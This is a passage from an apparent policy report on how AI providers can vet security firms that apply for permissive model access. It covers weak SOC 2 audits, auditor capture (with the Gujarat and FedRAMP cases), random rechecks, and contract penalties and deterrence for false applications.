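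IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable. Lazzarotti, writing as a lawyer in *The Delve Scandal*, argued that customers shouldn't treat a SOC 2 report as a formality.

According to DeepDelver, many large customers never read the company's SOC 2 report and just recorded that it had one. Others asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment. The company had never had a penetration test, and its risk assessment was Delve's standard one. It lost several deals while it tried to fix this. This is only one company's account, but it suggests that a reviewer can expose an empty report by asking for one or two of the documents that should support it.

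### BF Borgers, where a regulator could open the files

Financial auditing provides a better-documented case. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged BF Borgers, a Colorado accounting firm, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC found that staff had copied the working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new work. The papers also recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a total of $14 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it.

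The recycled paperwork resembles what DeepDelver described, but the SEC's findings are much stronger evidence because the SEC can demand an auditor's working papers, which record the work done. DeepDelver had to infer from the reports alone what the auditors had skipped.

The SEC could also enforce its decision, so listed companies that had used BF Borgers had to find new auditors. No single authority can tell everyone who holds a SOC 2 report from a discredited firm to discard it, so an AI provider has to identify those reports itself. It should keep a searchable record of who issued each certificate it accepts. If an audit firm loses its licence, or a story like Delve's breaks, the provider can then find the affected customers in minutes and ask them for other evidence.

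### When admission becomes a credential

Security firms have begun to advertise that an AI company has admitted them to its access programme. Admission suggests that a well-known company has investigated the firm and found it trustworthy, and the firm's clients have little idea what the investigation involved.

An access gate can fail when one provider accepts another's approval as evidence. Suppose a firm gets into one programme with a business registration and a SOC 2 report, then submits the same report to a second provider along with the first provider's approval. The second reviewer seems to have two pieces of evidence, but the approval is only the first reviewer's opinion of the same report. If the report is worthless, so are both approvals, yet a third provider would see that two respected companies had approved the firm.

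A firm may also mention one provider's approval without disclosing that two others refused it. Providers compete for customers just as auditors do, so a strict provider may lose business to a lenient one and come under pressure to relax its requirements.

A reviewer should therefore ask which tier the firm entered, when, and on what evidence, and then judge that evidence directly. If another provider admitted the firm earlier and has since monitored the firm's use of its model for a year without trouble, that record is also evidence about the firm's conduct, but the other provider would have to confirm it.

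### Warning signs and how to check them

**The certifier passes nearly everyone.** Reviewers can seldom check this directly, because few certifiers publish their pass rates. A high rate may also just mean that companies wait until they are ready before paying for an audit. Sales claims can still provide a clue. DeepDelver recalled Delve saying that none of its customers had ever failed an audit.

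The exceptions in SOC 2 reports are an indirect test of whether an auditor is too lenient. About 45% of the reports in CBIZ's sample had none. If an auditor's clients were typical, five such reports in a row would happen only about 2% of the time (0.45 to the power of five). Small companies with simple systems may well have fewer exceptions than the companies in CBIZ's sample, so five clean reports don't prove the auditor is lenient, but they are a good reason to look at how the auditor did the tests.

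An AI provider can check for **identical wording** better than most customers can, because it receives reports from many applicants and can compare each new one with earlier ones from the same auditor, if its confidentiality agreements allow this. The reviewer should ignore matches in the auditor's opinion and the list of criteria, where standard wording is normal. The description of the company's system and the test results should differ from client to client. DeepDelver found that comparing pages by eye didn't work, because a longer company name or a bigger logo shifted the text, but searching for a whole sentence did. The best sentences to search for are those with odd phrasing or grammatical mistakes.

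A reviewer with only one report can look for results that don't fit their controls, like the one about cyber insurance. The reviewer can also check whether the report covers the protections the company describes. DeepDelver gave the example of a Delve client whose report came from a more reputable audit firm. The firm's tests seemed specific to the client, but they didn't cover some of the protections in the description, which appeared to come from Delve's template.

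**A very short or very cheap audit is a warning sign.** The reviewer can check the dates in the report. If a Type II report covers three months and the auditor signed it two days after they ended, the auditor had little time to examine the last of the evidence. The reviewer can also ask when the company hired the auditor, when the auditor asked for evidence and who at the company answered the questions. A real audit involves emails and meetings that an honest applicant can easily describe.

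The report doesn't give the price, but the applicant knows it. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2. When the company mentioned a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have been paid only $30 an hour.

**An unknown issuer** is the easiest sign to check. Only a licensed accounting firm may issue a SOC 2 report, and CPAverify, a public database run by the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA), shows whether a licence is active. The SEC and the tax authorities use it in their investigations, according to NASBA's *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies*. The reviewer should check that the licence number in the report belongs to the firm on the cover. That check alone would have exposed at least one draft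 in the Delve files.

The next step is to look up the firm's peer review, in which another accountant inspects a sample of its work, normally every three years. SOC2Auditors, a website for buyers of these reports, points out that many buyers confirm only that a firm has enrolled in the review programme. Enrolment proves little, because a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months later, according to Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. The reviewer needs to read the result and check whether the inspector looked at any SOC 2 work.

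A bad result is much more informative than a good one. The AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) shows that from 2022 to 2024, 82% of firms that had the more thorough type of review passed outright, 12% passed with deficiencies and 6% failed. In 2024, inspectors found that 12% of the jobs they examined seriously breached professional standards. These figures cover all kinds of accounting work, so the rates for SOC 2 could be quite different.

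These look-ups mainly catch issuers that don't exist, aren't licensed or have never been inspected. None of them would have caught BF Borgers early, since it was a licensed firm that regulators knew well.

An applicant with a suspect certificate may have been deceived. A small company, for example, may have paid for an audit in good faith without knowing that the auditor checked nothing. The reviewer can treat the certificate as missing and ask for other evidence, such as a long-running bug bounty programme, which is much harder to produce from a template.

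## Checking whether the auditor is independent of the client

A skilled auditor with a valid licence and a good peer review can still write reports that favour the companies that pay for them. Auditor capture occurs when an auditor comes to serve the interests of the client it is meant to check. It differs from incompetence, where the auditor honestly looks for problems and misses them, and from fraud, where the auditor knowingly signs a false report.

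A single bad report seldom shows why the audit failed. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*). The auditors may not have known what to look for, may have been too friendly with the managers to press them, or may have lied. The managers could also have unlocked the doors for the visit.

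The best way to tell capture from incompetence is to see whether the same auditor gets stricter when someone other than the client hires and pays it. The distinction matters because training helps an incompetent auditor and a regulator can take away a fraudulent one's licence, but neither remedy addresses the cause of capture. A captured auditor already knows how to do the job and may believe that its reports are fair. Capture can also turn into fraud if the auditor goes from giving a client the benefit of the doubt to making up results.

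### How auditors come to favour their clients

The most obvious threat to an auditor's independence is that the client pays the auditor and can dismiss it. An auditor that reports a serious failure may lose next year's fee.

The auditor may also sell the client advice. Suppose an accounting firm earns $20,000 a year from auditing a company's security and $200,000 from consulting for it. A harsh audit would put both at risk. The firm may even test controls that its own consultants designed. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors were more lax when they had lucrative chances to sell other services, much like the New York garages that both tested and repaired cars.

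Long acquaintance with a client gradually weakens an auditor's independence. An auditor who has had lunch with the same security manager every spring for eight years will find it awkward to call that manager's explanation inadequate.

Finally, an auditor may depend on one large client. An audit firm with 200 clients can withstand losing any one of them, while a firm with five may not survive losing the biggest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes some evidence of this from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. A security auditor could similarly depend on a software company like Delve that sends it most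 of its work. Each applicant would then look like a small customer, but the auditor would still have a strong reason to keep the software company happy.

A reviewer can ask about all four.

| Route | Question | Answer that calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| The client pays and can dismiss | Who chose the auditor, and when did the company last change auditors? | It changed auditors just after a report with several exceptions |
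| The auditor also sells advice | What else have the auditor and its sister companies sold the applicant in the past two years? | They designed or installed controls that the auditor then tested |
| Long acquaintance | How long has the same person led the audit, and has that person ever worked for the applicant? | Eight years, or yes |
| Dependence on one client | How much of the auditor's income comes from the applicant, or from whoever introduced them? | Most of it |

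The auditor will know the answer to the last question, even if the applicant doesn't. These answers help a reviewer decide which reports deserve an hour of checking instead of ten minutes, but none of them proves that the client has captured the auditor.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that these arrangements distort audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor is supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure what the factory's pipes and chimneys discharge. Originally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

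Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Despite these rules, auditors and plants both said that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed the price reported paying about $480 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so presumably many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

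Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for audits by private firms. They randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
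- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, and nothing from the plant. This was enough to do the job and make a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these "backchecks" but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

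The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but according to the backchecks only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick one in that range, because the plant passes without its smoke looking suspiciously clean.

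Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. But auditors under the new rules still reported far more readings just below the particle limit than the backchecks found.

Incompetence can't explain this, because auditors could evidently measure the pollution when they had a reason to. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules.

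About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The proportion of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters.

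The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in the audits. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the high readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

### Which parts of the reform deserve the credit

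Because chance decided which plants got the new rules, the rules almost certainly caused the difference in reporting. But the plants got all the rules together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the random assignment of auditors, the central pool, the backchecks and the accuracy bonus.

There is weaker evidence about two of the parts, the bonus and the backchecks. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and stayed flat at the other plants. The bonus is the most likely cause, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also a hint that backchecks mattered by themselves. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise visit, perhaps because they realised that those plants could be visited too.

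Duflo and colleagues doubt that most parts of the reform would have worked alone. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. Checks help less if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still get work. An auditor can also accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

Italy is a better test of assignment by itself. Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their own towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with random assignment as each auditor's term ran out, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. For a while, some towns had assigned auditors and others still had auditors chosen by the mayor. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared them and found that towns with assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more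 debt. The effect was greatest where the risk of capture had been highest.

The Italian study is less direct evidence than the Gujarat experiment because it measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits. The reform worked better where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that a randomly assigned auditor may be less biased but may also know less about the job. This could easily happen in security, if an auditor who knows only cloud software were assigned to a company that runs power stations.

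Gujarat made random assignment a statewide rule in 2015. Software now matches auditors with plants so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, mentions random assignment and double-checking as "part of" what the experiment tested, so the state may have left out the accuracy bonus. Having plants pay again isn't necessarily a step backwards, because a plant that can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee has little except a bribe to offer in exchange for a favourable report.

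### What the payer changes in factory audits

Brands often require audits of working conditions at their overseas suppliers, and either the brand or the supplier may pay. Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same supplier before.

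The second result could mean that auditors grow too close to their clients. But returning auditors, even independent ones, may also overlook new problems because they concentrate on the ones they found last time. Sending a new auditor would help in either case.

Some of the other differences had no obvious connection with independence. Auditors with more training in audit skills reported more violations, about one extra for every seven courses. Compared with all-male teams, mixed teams reported 7% more violations and all-female teams 6% more. Teams with a longer-serving member also reported more, though the gain shrank with each additional year of service. A completely independent auditor can still miss a lot, so a reviewer who has confirmed independence also needs to ask who carried out the audit.

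Short and colleagues compared each supplier with itself over time, which rules out the possibility that suppliers who pay for audits are just better run. They also adjusted for the number of previous audits, because violations tended to fall with each one. But they didn't decide at random who paid for each audit, and nobody repeated the audits as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so in some cases the lower count of violations may have been correct.

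An 8% difference is tiny compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, although the two studies measure different things. One likely reason is that the auditing company also had brands as customers, and it could have lost their business after a scandal at a factory. In Gujarat, the plant chose the auditor, negotiated the price and could hire somebody else the next year, while the regulator hardly looked at the reports. A reviewer shouldn't reject a SOC 2 report just because the applicant paid for it, since nearly every applicant does. The report is more worrying if the applicant also picked the cheapest auditor and nobody has ever checked that auditor's work.

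### FedRAMP and Microsoft's government cloud

FedRAMP is the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. A cloud company hires and pays an accredited firm to assess its service, and FedRAMP's own staff then review the evidence. (Accreditation as a FedRAMP assessor is also one of the proofs that Anthropic accepts from penetration testing firms.)

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the assessment of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. Microsoft hired the assessor Coalfire and later replaced it with Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Yet both recommended the product, ProPublica wrote in a follow-up article.

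They could say this privately because FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism that they didn't want to raise with their clients or put in official reports. People who had worked with the programme told ProPublica that this back channel revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed. But a programme that needs such a channel has more or less accepted that its official reports will understate problems.

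FedRAMP's staff wanted diagrams showing where data in GCC High was encrypted as it moved between servers. They ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours, without getting enough detail. A new team tried again in 2024 but managed to examine only two of the product's many services. Its summary mentioned a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway in December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because agencies were already using it.

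Kratos stands by its assessment and "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It said that Microsoft had supplied all the diagrams FedRAMP's rules required and that its talks with FedRAMP were not a back channel. FedRAMP had put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors extra training. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to respond.

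Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and knew of no back channel. John Bergin, who dealt with FedRAMP for the company, said there was no standard for the drawings, so something was always missing. In a public reply, Microsoft called the coverage "flawed reporting" and said GCC High had been through an exhaustive technical review. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, denied that paying assessors this way creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who behave professionally. It said an assessor with concerns should record them formally.

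The evidence that Microsoft's assessors were captured rests mainly on one anonymous reviewer's account of private conversations. Kratos may honestly have thought the documents were good enough when FedRAMP wanted more. If the reviewer is right, the assessors knew what was missing and told the government, but kept it out of the reports their client was paying for.

The final approval is harder to blame on fees, because Microsoft didn't pay FedRAMP's staff. The Justice Department had deployed GCC High in 2020 and pressed FedRAMP to approve it, and by 2024 a refusal would have disrupted several agencies. An AI provider could face the same pressure to approve an important customer if it let the customer start work before the audit was finished.

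Bergin also argued that FedRAMP approves the assessment firms, so if it didn't trust Kratos's answers, it should have raised that with Kratos. Anyone who publishes a list of acceptable auditors is open to the same objection. An AI provider can avoid it by accepting reports from any licensed firm, but then it has no influence over the auditors.

With the applicant's written permission, a reviewer can call the auditor without the applicant on the line and ask what the auditor requested and didn't get. The auditor may be guarded because the applicant is still the client, but a careful auditor should be able to answer. If the applicant refuses permission, the reviewer can learn something from that too.

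### What AI providers could change

A provider could go further and choose the auditor itself. This probably wouldn't work for SOC 2 reports or ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, because a company gets one and shows it to all its customers, and few companies would replace their auditor to please a single supplier. But an assigned auditor could do a much smaller job, such as a one-day check of the five or six controls that matter most for permissive access. The provider would draw the auditor at random from those who know the applicant's kind of system, which would reduce the expertise problem that Vannutelli found. The applicant would pay a fixed fee, as plants in Gujarat now do.

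But providers aren't neutral, because they earn money from the customers they admit. An auditor who wants more assignments may notice that the provider prefers quick approvals. A separate body could assign the auditors instead and pay them from a pool that all the providers contribute to. A security firm that applied to both Anthropic and OpenAI would then need only one audit, but both companies would repeat any mistake the auditor made.

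Re-audits are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy, because a provider whose contracts allow them can commission them without anyone else's agreement. They are also an efficient way to monitor auditors. If the provider rechecks a random 20% of audits and an auditor has ten clients among its customers, the provider has an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of that auditor's audits (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Even at a rate of 10%, the chance is 65%. An auditor with only one client in the programme would face only a 10% or 20% chance, so the provider should recheck a larger share of the audits from firms with few clients there.

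Security is harder to recheck than pollution. The colleges in Gujarat could take a second sample from the same pipe ten days later, but an inspector who arrives in December can't observe how a company handled its logins in March. The recheck has to rely on records from the period, such as the dates on which staff left and the dates on which their accounts closed. The provider should therefore require customers to keep those records. (Covert tests of the gate are a different tool, and they check the provider's reviewers as well.)

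The costs needn't be enormous. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. For an AI programme, suppose a provider has 500 organisations with permissive access and rechecks 10% of them a year at $6,000 each. That would cost $300,000 a year, or $600 per customer. The provider should pay for the rechecks, because the point of a recheck is that the customer has no say in it. It can recover the cost through its prices, which would spread it across large and small customers. The fee for the first audit should probably depend on the applicant's size.

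Governments could pay the auditors instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something similar for an American scheme that gives "trusted partners" early access to powerful models. Research centres that the federal government already funds would check how officials evaluate the models, because these centres don't depend on money from AI developers. The proposal also asks the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, since there are currently none. It argues that the extra cost is manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings. But publicly funded reviewers depend on government budgets. FedRAMP has shrunk to about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, and former staff told ProPublica that it has become little more than a rubber stamp.

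Most of the recent thinking about auditors' independence concerns audits of the AI companies themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Such moves raise suspicions even when nobody has done anything wrong. The Justice Department official who approved Microsoft's GCC High joined the company in 2025, and Microsoft had to deny that the two events were connected.

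Brundage and colleagues also call for an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test or assess AI systems and might gain from a larger market for audits, but these two proposals would mostly make auditors' work harder.

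An AI provider could apply the disclosure rule to its applicants now by adding the questions in the table above to its form. The rest would require agreement among competitors or a new institution, and the industry's latest commitments don't go that far. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). It also lets each company hire its own auditor, the arrangement Gujarat abandoned.

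## Setting penalties for false statements and material breach

A recheck that exposes a customer's false statement achieves little if the customer loses nothing as a result. The provider's options depend on its contract with the customer and the law behind it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public terms both let them cut a customer off quickly, but do much less to make lying expensive.

### False statements and broken promises

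Contract law treats a false statement made to get a contract differently from a promise broken afterwards. Suppose a testing firm states in its application that all its staff have passed background checks, and the provider approves it. If the firm had never checked half of them, it has committed misrepresentation, because it made a false statement of fact that persuaded the provider to agree. If the statement was true when the firm applied, but the firm promised to keep it true and later hired six people without checking them, it has breached the contract.

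A breach of contract is material if it is serious enough to let the other party end the contract. American courts often weigh five factors listed in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law: how much of the expected benefit the injured party lost, whether money can make up for it, how much the party at fault would lose if the contract ended, how likely that party is to fix the failure, and whether it acted in good faith. A firm that replaced its API keys a day after a seven-day deadline probably wouldn't be in material breach, but one that let its clients use the model directly probably would be, because the provider agreed to loosen the safeguards only for the people it had vetted. Many cases in between are arguable, so lawyers often specify in the contract that particular failures count as material.

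The usual remedy for misrepresentation is rescission, which undoes the contract as if the parties had never made it. This works well enough for the sale of a house, but an AI provider can only refund the fees and can't take back the exploits the model has already written.

If the applicant lied knowingly, the provider can also sue for fraud. It has to prove that it relied on the lie, so a provider that never read the form would have a weak case. In California, fraud can also bring punitive damages, which a breach of contract alone can't. In one California case, a parts maker called Dana changed the hardness of the clutches it supplied to Robinson Helicopter but kept certifying with each delivery that they met the agreed specification. A jury awarded Robinson about $1.5 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages. In 2004 the California Supreme Court ruled that Robinson could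 sue for fraud even though a contract covered the same clutches. The ruling was narrow and concerned false statements that exposed Robinson to claims from people who might get hurt. A provider might be in a similar position if a customer lied to get a model and then used it to attack a hospital.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms allow

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, either side can end the contract for the other's material breach on 30 days' notice, unless the other side fixes the breach in that time. Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

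Anthropic doesn't have to wait thirty days before cutting off a suspected criminal's access to a model that writes exploits. It can suspend all or part of the service if it reasonably believes that the customer's use violates the usage policy or certain other rules. It must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer, but the suspension clause sets no notice period, and Anthropic isn't liable for any losses the suspension causes.

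This power concerns how a customer uses the service, so it doesn't clearly cover a company that lied about its background checks but has used the model only for honest work. The lie also wouldn't obviously break the customer's warranties, which are the facts it guarantees in the contract. Those cover its authority to sign, its own corporate rules and its rights to the data it submits, but not the truth of an application for permissive access.

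The terms of the access programme may fill this gap. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers to accept any extra programme terms before they get access, and allow Anthropic to suspend or end that access "with notice, if any", as those terms specify. Applicants see the extra terms in Anthropic's application portal, but its public help page doesn't reproduce them. On that page, Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving clients without approval is also grounds for removal. The page lists no penalty for a false attestation, though the terms in the portal may well contain one.

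OpenAI was more explicit in an August 2026 version of its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which still used the programme's old name. Each customer had to guarantee that its application was true "in all respects". A false or misleading answer counted as a material breach, as did failing to report that an answer had gone out of date. OpenAI could then end access without a refund, demand more documents or take legal action. If somebody misused the approved accounts and OpenAI had to pay a third party as a result, the customer had to cover the cost, and the usual limits on the customer's liability did not apply.

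The person signing the form vouched for it only to the best of their knowledge, after proper inquiry, while the company's guarantee had no such qualification. If an IT manager honestly overlooked a contractor's laptop, the company was still in material breach, even though the manager had told the truth as far as they knew it. This is sensible because it stops a company from using a badly informed employee as an excuse. But "in all respects" also covers trivial mistakes, so OpenAI would have to decide which ones to punish. In its current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI warns only that inaccurate information may lead to "delays or failure to onboard".

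The May 2025 version of OpenAI's general Services Agreement gives a customer 30 days to fix a material breach. It caps most liability at the amount paid in the previous twelve months. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports the same cap in the January 2026 version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| False answer on an application | No penalty in the published terms | Material breach, under the August 2026 addendum |
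| Suspension | No notice period, if Anthropic reasonably believes the customer is breaking its rules on use | Without notice where reasonably necessary |
| Ending the main contract for a material breach | 30 days' notice, unless the customer fixes the breach | The customer has 30 days to fix the breach |
| Limit on what the customer may owe | Twelve months' fees, except for certain claims by third parties | None for breaches of the addendum |
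| Fixed sum for a false statement | None published | None published |

Several other remedies are missing from the published documents. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims a right to send an inspector or commission the kind of re-audit that worked in Gujarat. Neither says how long a ban lasts or whether it extends to a new company with the same owners, and neither commits to warning the other. After cutting off a customer, OpenAI may share information about abusive content to protect third parties, but a false answer on a form probably doesn't count as abusive content.

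The 30-day period also leaves it unclear whether a customer can cure a lie by making it true later. A firm that falsely claimed to run background checks could start running them in the two weeks after the provider found out, then argue that it had cured the breach. A provider can avoid this argument by stating in its programme terms that a knowingly false answer ends access at once, whatever the customer does afterwards.

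### When lying pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against the likely cost. On that view, lying on an application pays if:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a firm doesn't qualify for permissive access but could make an extra $200,000 by lying to get it. If the provider has a 5% chance of catching the lie, the penalty must exceed $4 million for lying to lose the firm money on average, because 5% of $4 million is $200,000. If the chance is 50%, the penalty need only exceed $400,000.

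Now suppose the only penalty is removal, and that the service is worth another $100,000 to the firm when the provider removes it.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | Expected cost of removal alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 million | $5,000 |
| 20% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $100,000 |

If the provider catches 5% of liars, a firm that lies to make $200,000 faces an expected loss of $5,000 from removal. Removal wouldn't deter the firm even if the provider caught every liar, because it would cost the firm $100,000 and still leave it $100,000 ahead.

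Suing for breach of contract doesn't close the gap. Ordinary damages compensate the provider for its own loss, and a liar who paid every bill may not have cost it anything. Anthropic's terms also exclude punitive damages and limit what either side owes to twelve months' fees. A firm that had paid $60,000 would therefore face an expected cost of $3,000 at a 5% chance of detection. (The limit probably wouldn't protect a firm that committed fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, decided in 2025, the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, although it can limit them for an ordinary breach.)

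A provider also can't write a $4 million fine into the contract, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish. In California, a business contract can fix the damages in advance, but the sum has to be reasonable given the harm the parties could foresee when they signed. A provider could probably justify a sum that covers the cost of investigating the customer, reviewing its logs and repeating the audit, but that might come to only $50,000.

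It is therefore more practical to raise the chance of detection, by testing the gate and watching what customers do. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much better evidence that likely punishment deters crime than that severe punishment does. A provider can also reduce the gain from lying. If limiting new customers' access for the first three months cuts what a liar can make in that time from $200,000 to $20,000, the penalty needed at a 5% chance of detection falls to $400,000.

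The formula leaves out reputation, which could matter more than anything in the contract. A well-known security firm that lied to Anthropic could lose clients worth many times the value of the service if they found out. But they would find out only if someone told them, and a provider should be certain of its facts before announcing that it has removed a firm.

The formula also treats every false statement as a deliberate lie. As the defence contractors' scores suggested, many are probably mistakes, and a large penalty for mistakes would deter careful companies with good lawyers. A provider needs to make it easy to admit mistakes. At present an Anthropic applicant can't edit an application after submitting it, so a company that later discovers an error needs some other way to report it.

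### Applicants with nothing to lose

Steven Shavell described a limit on financial penalties in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person can't lose more than they own. If a criminal sets up a company to apply and leaves $5,000 in its bank account, a $4 million penalty costs the company no more than a $5,000 one. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of either is $250.

Distance has much the same effect. Anthropic's terms send disputes to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else. If the customer's owners and money are in a country whose courts won't enforce the arbitrator's decision, Anthropic could win the case, collect nothing, and still have legal fees to pay.

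The unlimited liability that OpenAI imposes on customers is a serious threat to a bank but not to a shell company, which has little to lose. Large contractual penalties therefore mainly influence established firms, most of which had no intention of misusing the model. The penalties are still useful because they give these firms a reason to check their staff and monitor their contractors.

A deposit would avoid the problem of collecting a penalty, since the provider would already have the money. With a 5% chance of detection, a $50,000 deposit adds only $2,500 to the expected cost of lying, but an impostor would have to raise the full $50,000 first, as would an honest three-person testing firm. A parent company's guarantee costs less, though only subsidiaries can offer one. Insurance is of limited use because insurers generally don't cover deliberate wrongdoing. It might compensate the victims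 of a careless customer, but it won't deter a criminal.

The threat of prison can deter people who have no money, if the police can reach them. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld the fraud conviction of a contractor who had won painting work by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, whether or not he had meant to cause his customer a financial loss. Prosecutors might bring a similar case against someone who lied to get a model, but they would have to show that the lie was meant to obtain "money or property", and it isn't obvious that the use of a model qualifies. The government decides whether to prosecute, so a provider can't promise prosecution as a penalty.

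### What stronger penalties look like

The False Claims Act, the law under which MORSECORP settled over its false security score, raises both the penalty and the chance of detection. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who signs without consulting the IT department may be liable.

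The law improves detection by paying informants. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Employees often know about security failures that outsiders can't see. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought a lawsuit that the university and its research arm settled for $875,000 in 2025. The government alleged, among other things, that the university had reported a security score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist. The settlement included no admission of liability.

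In the year to September 2025, the Justice Department settled nine cybersecurity cases under the act for a total of about $53 million, an average of just under $6 million. In one case, Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold government agencies systems with security weaknesses. The government argued that the company's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems.

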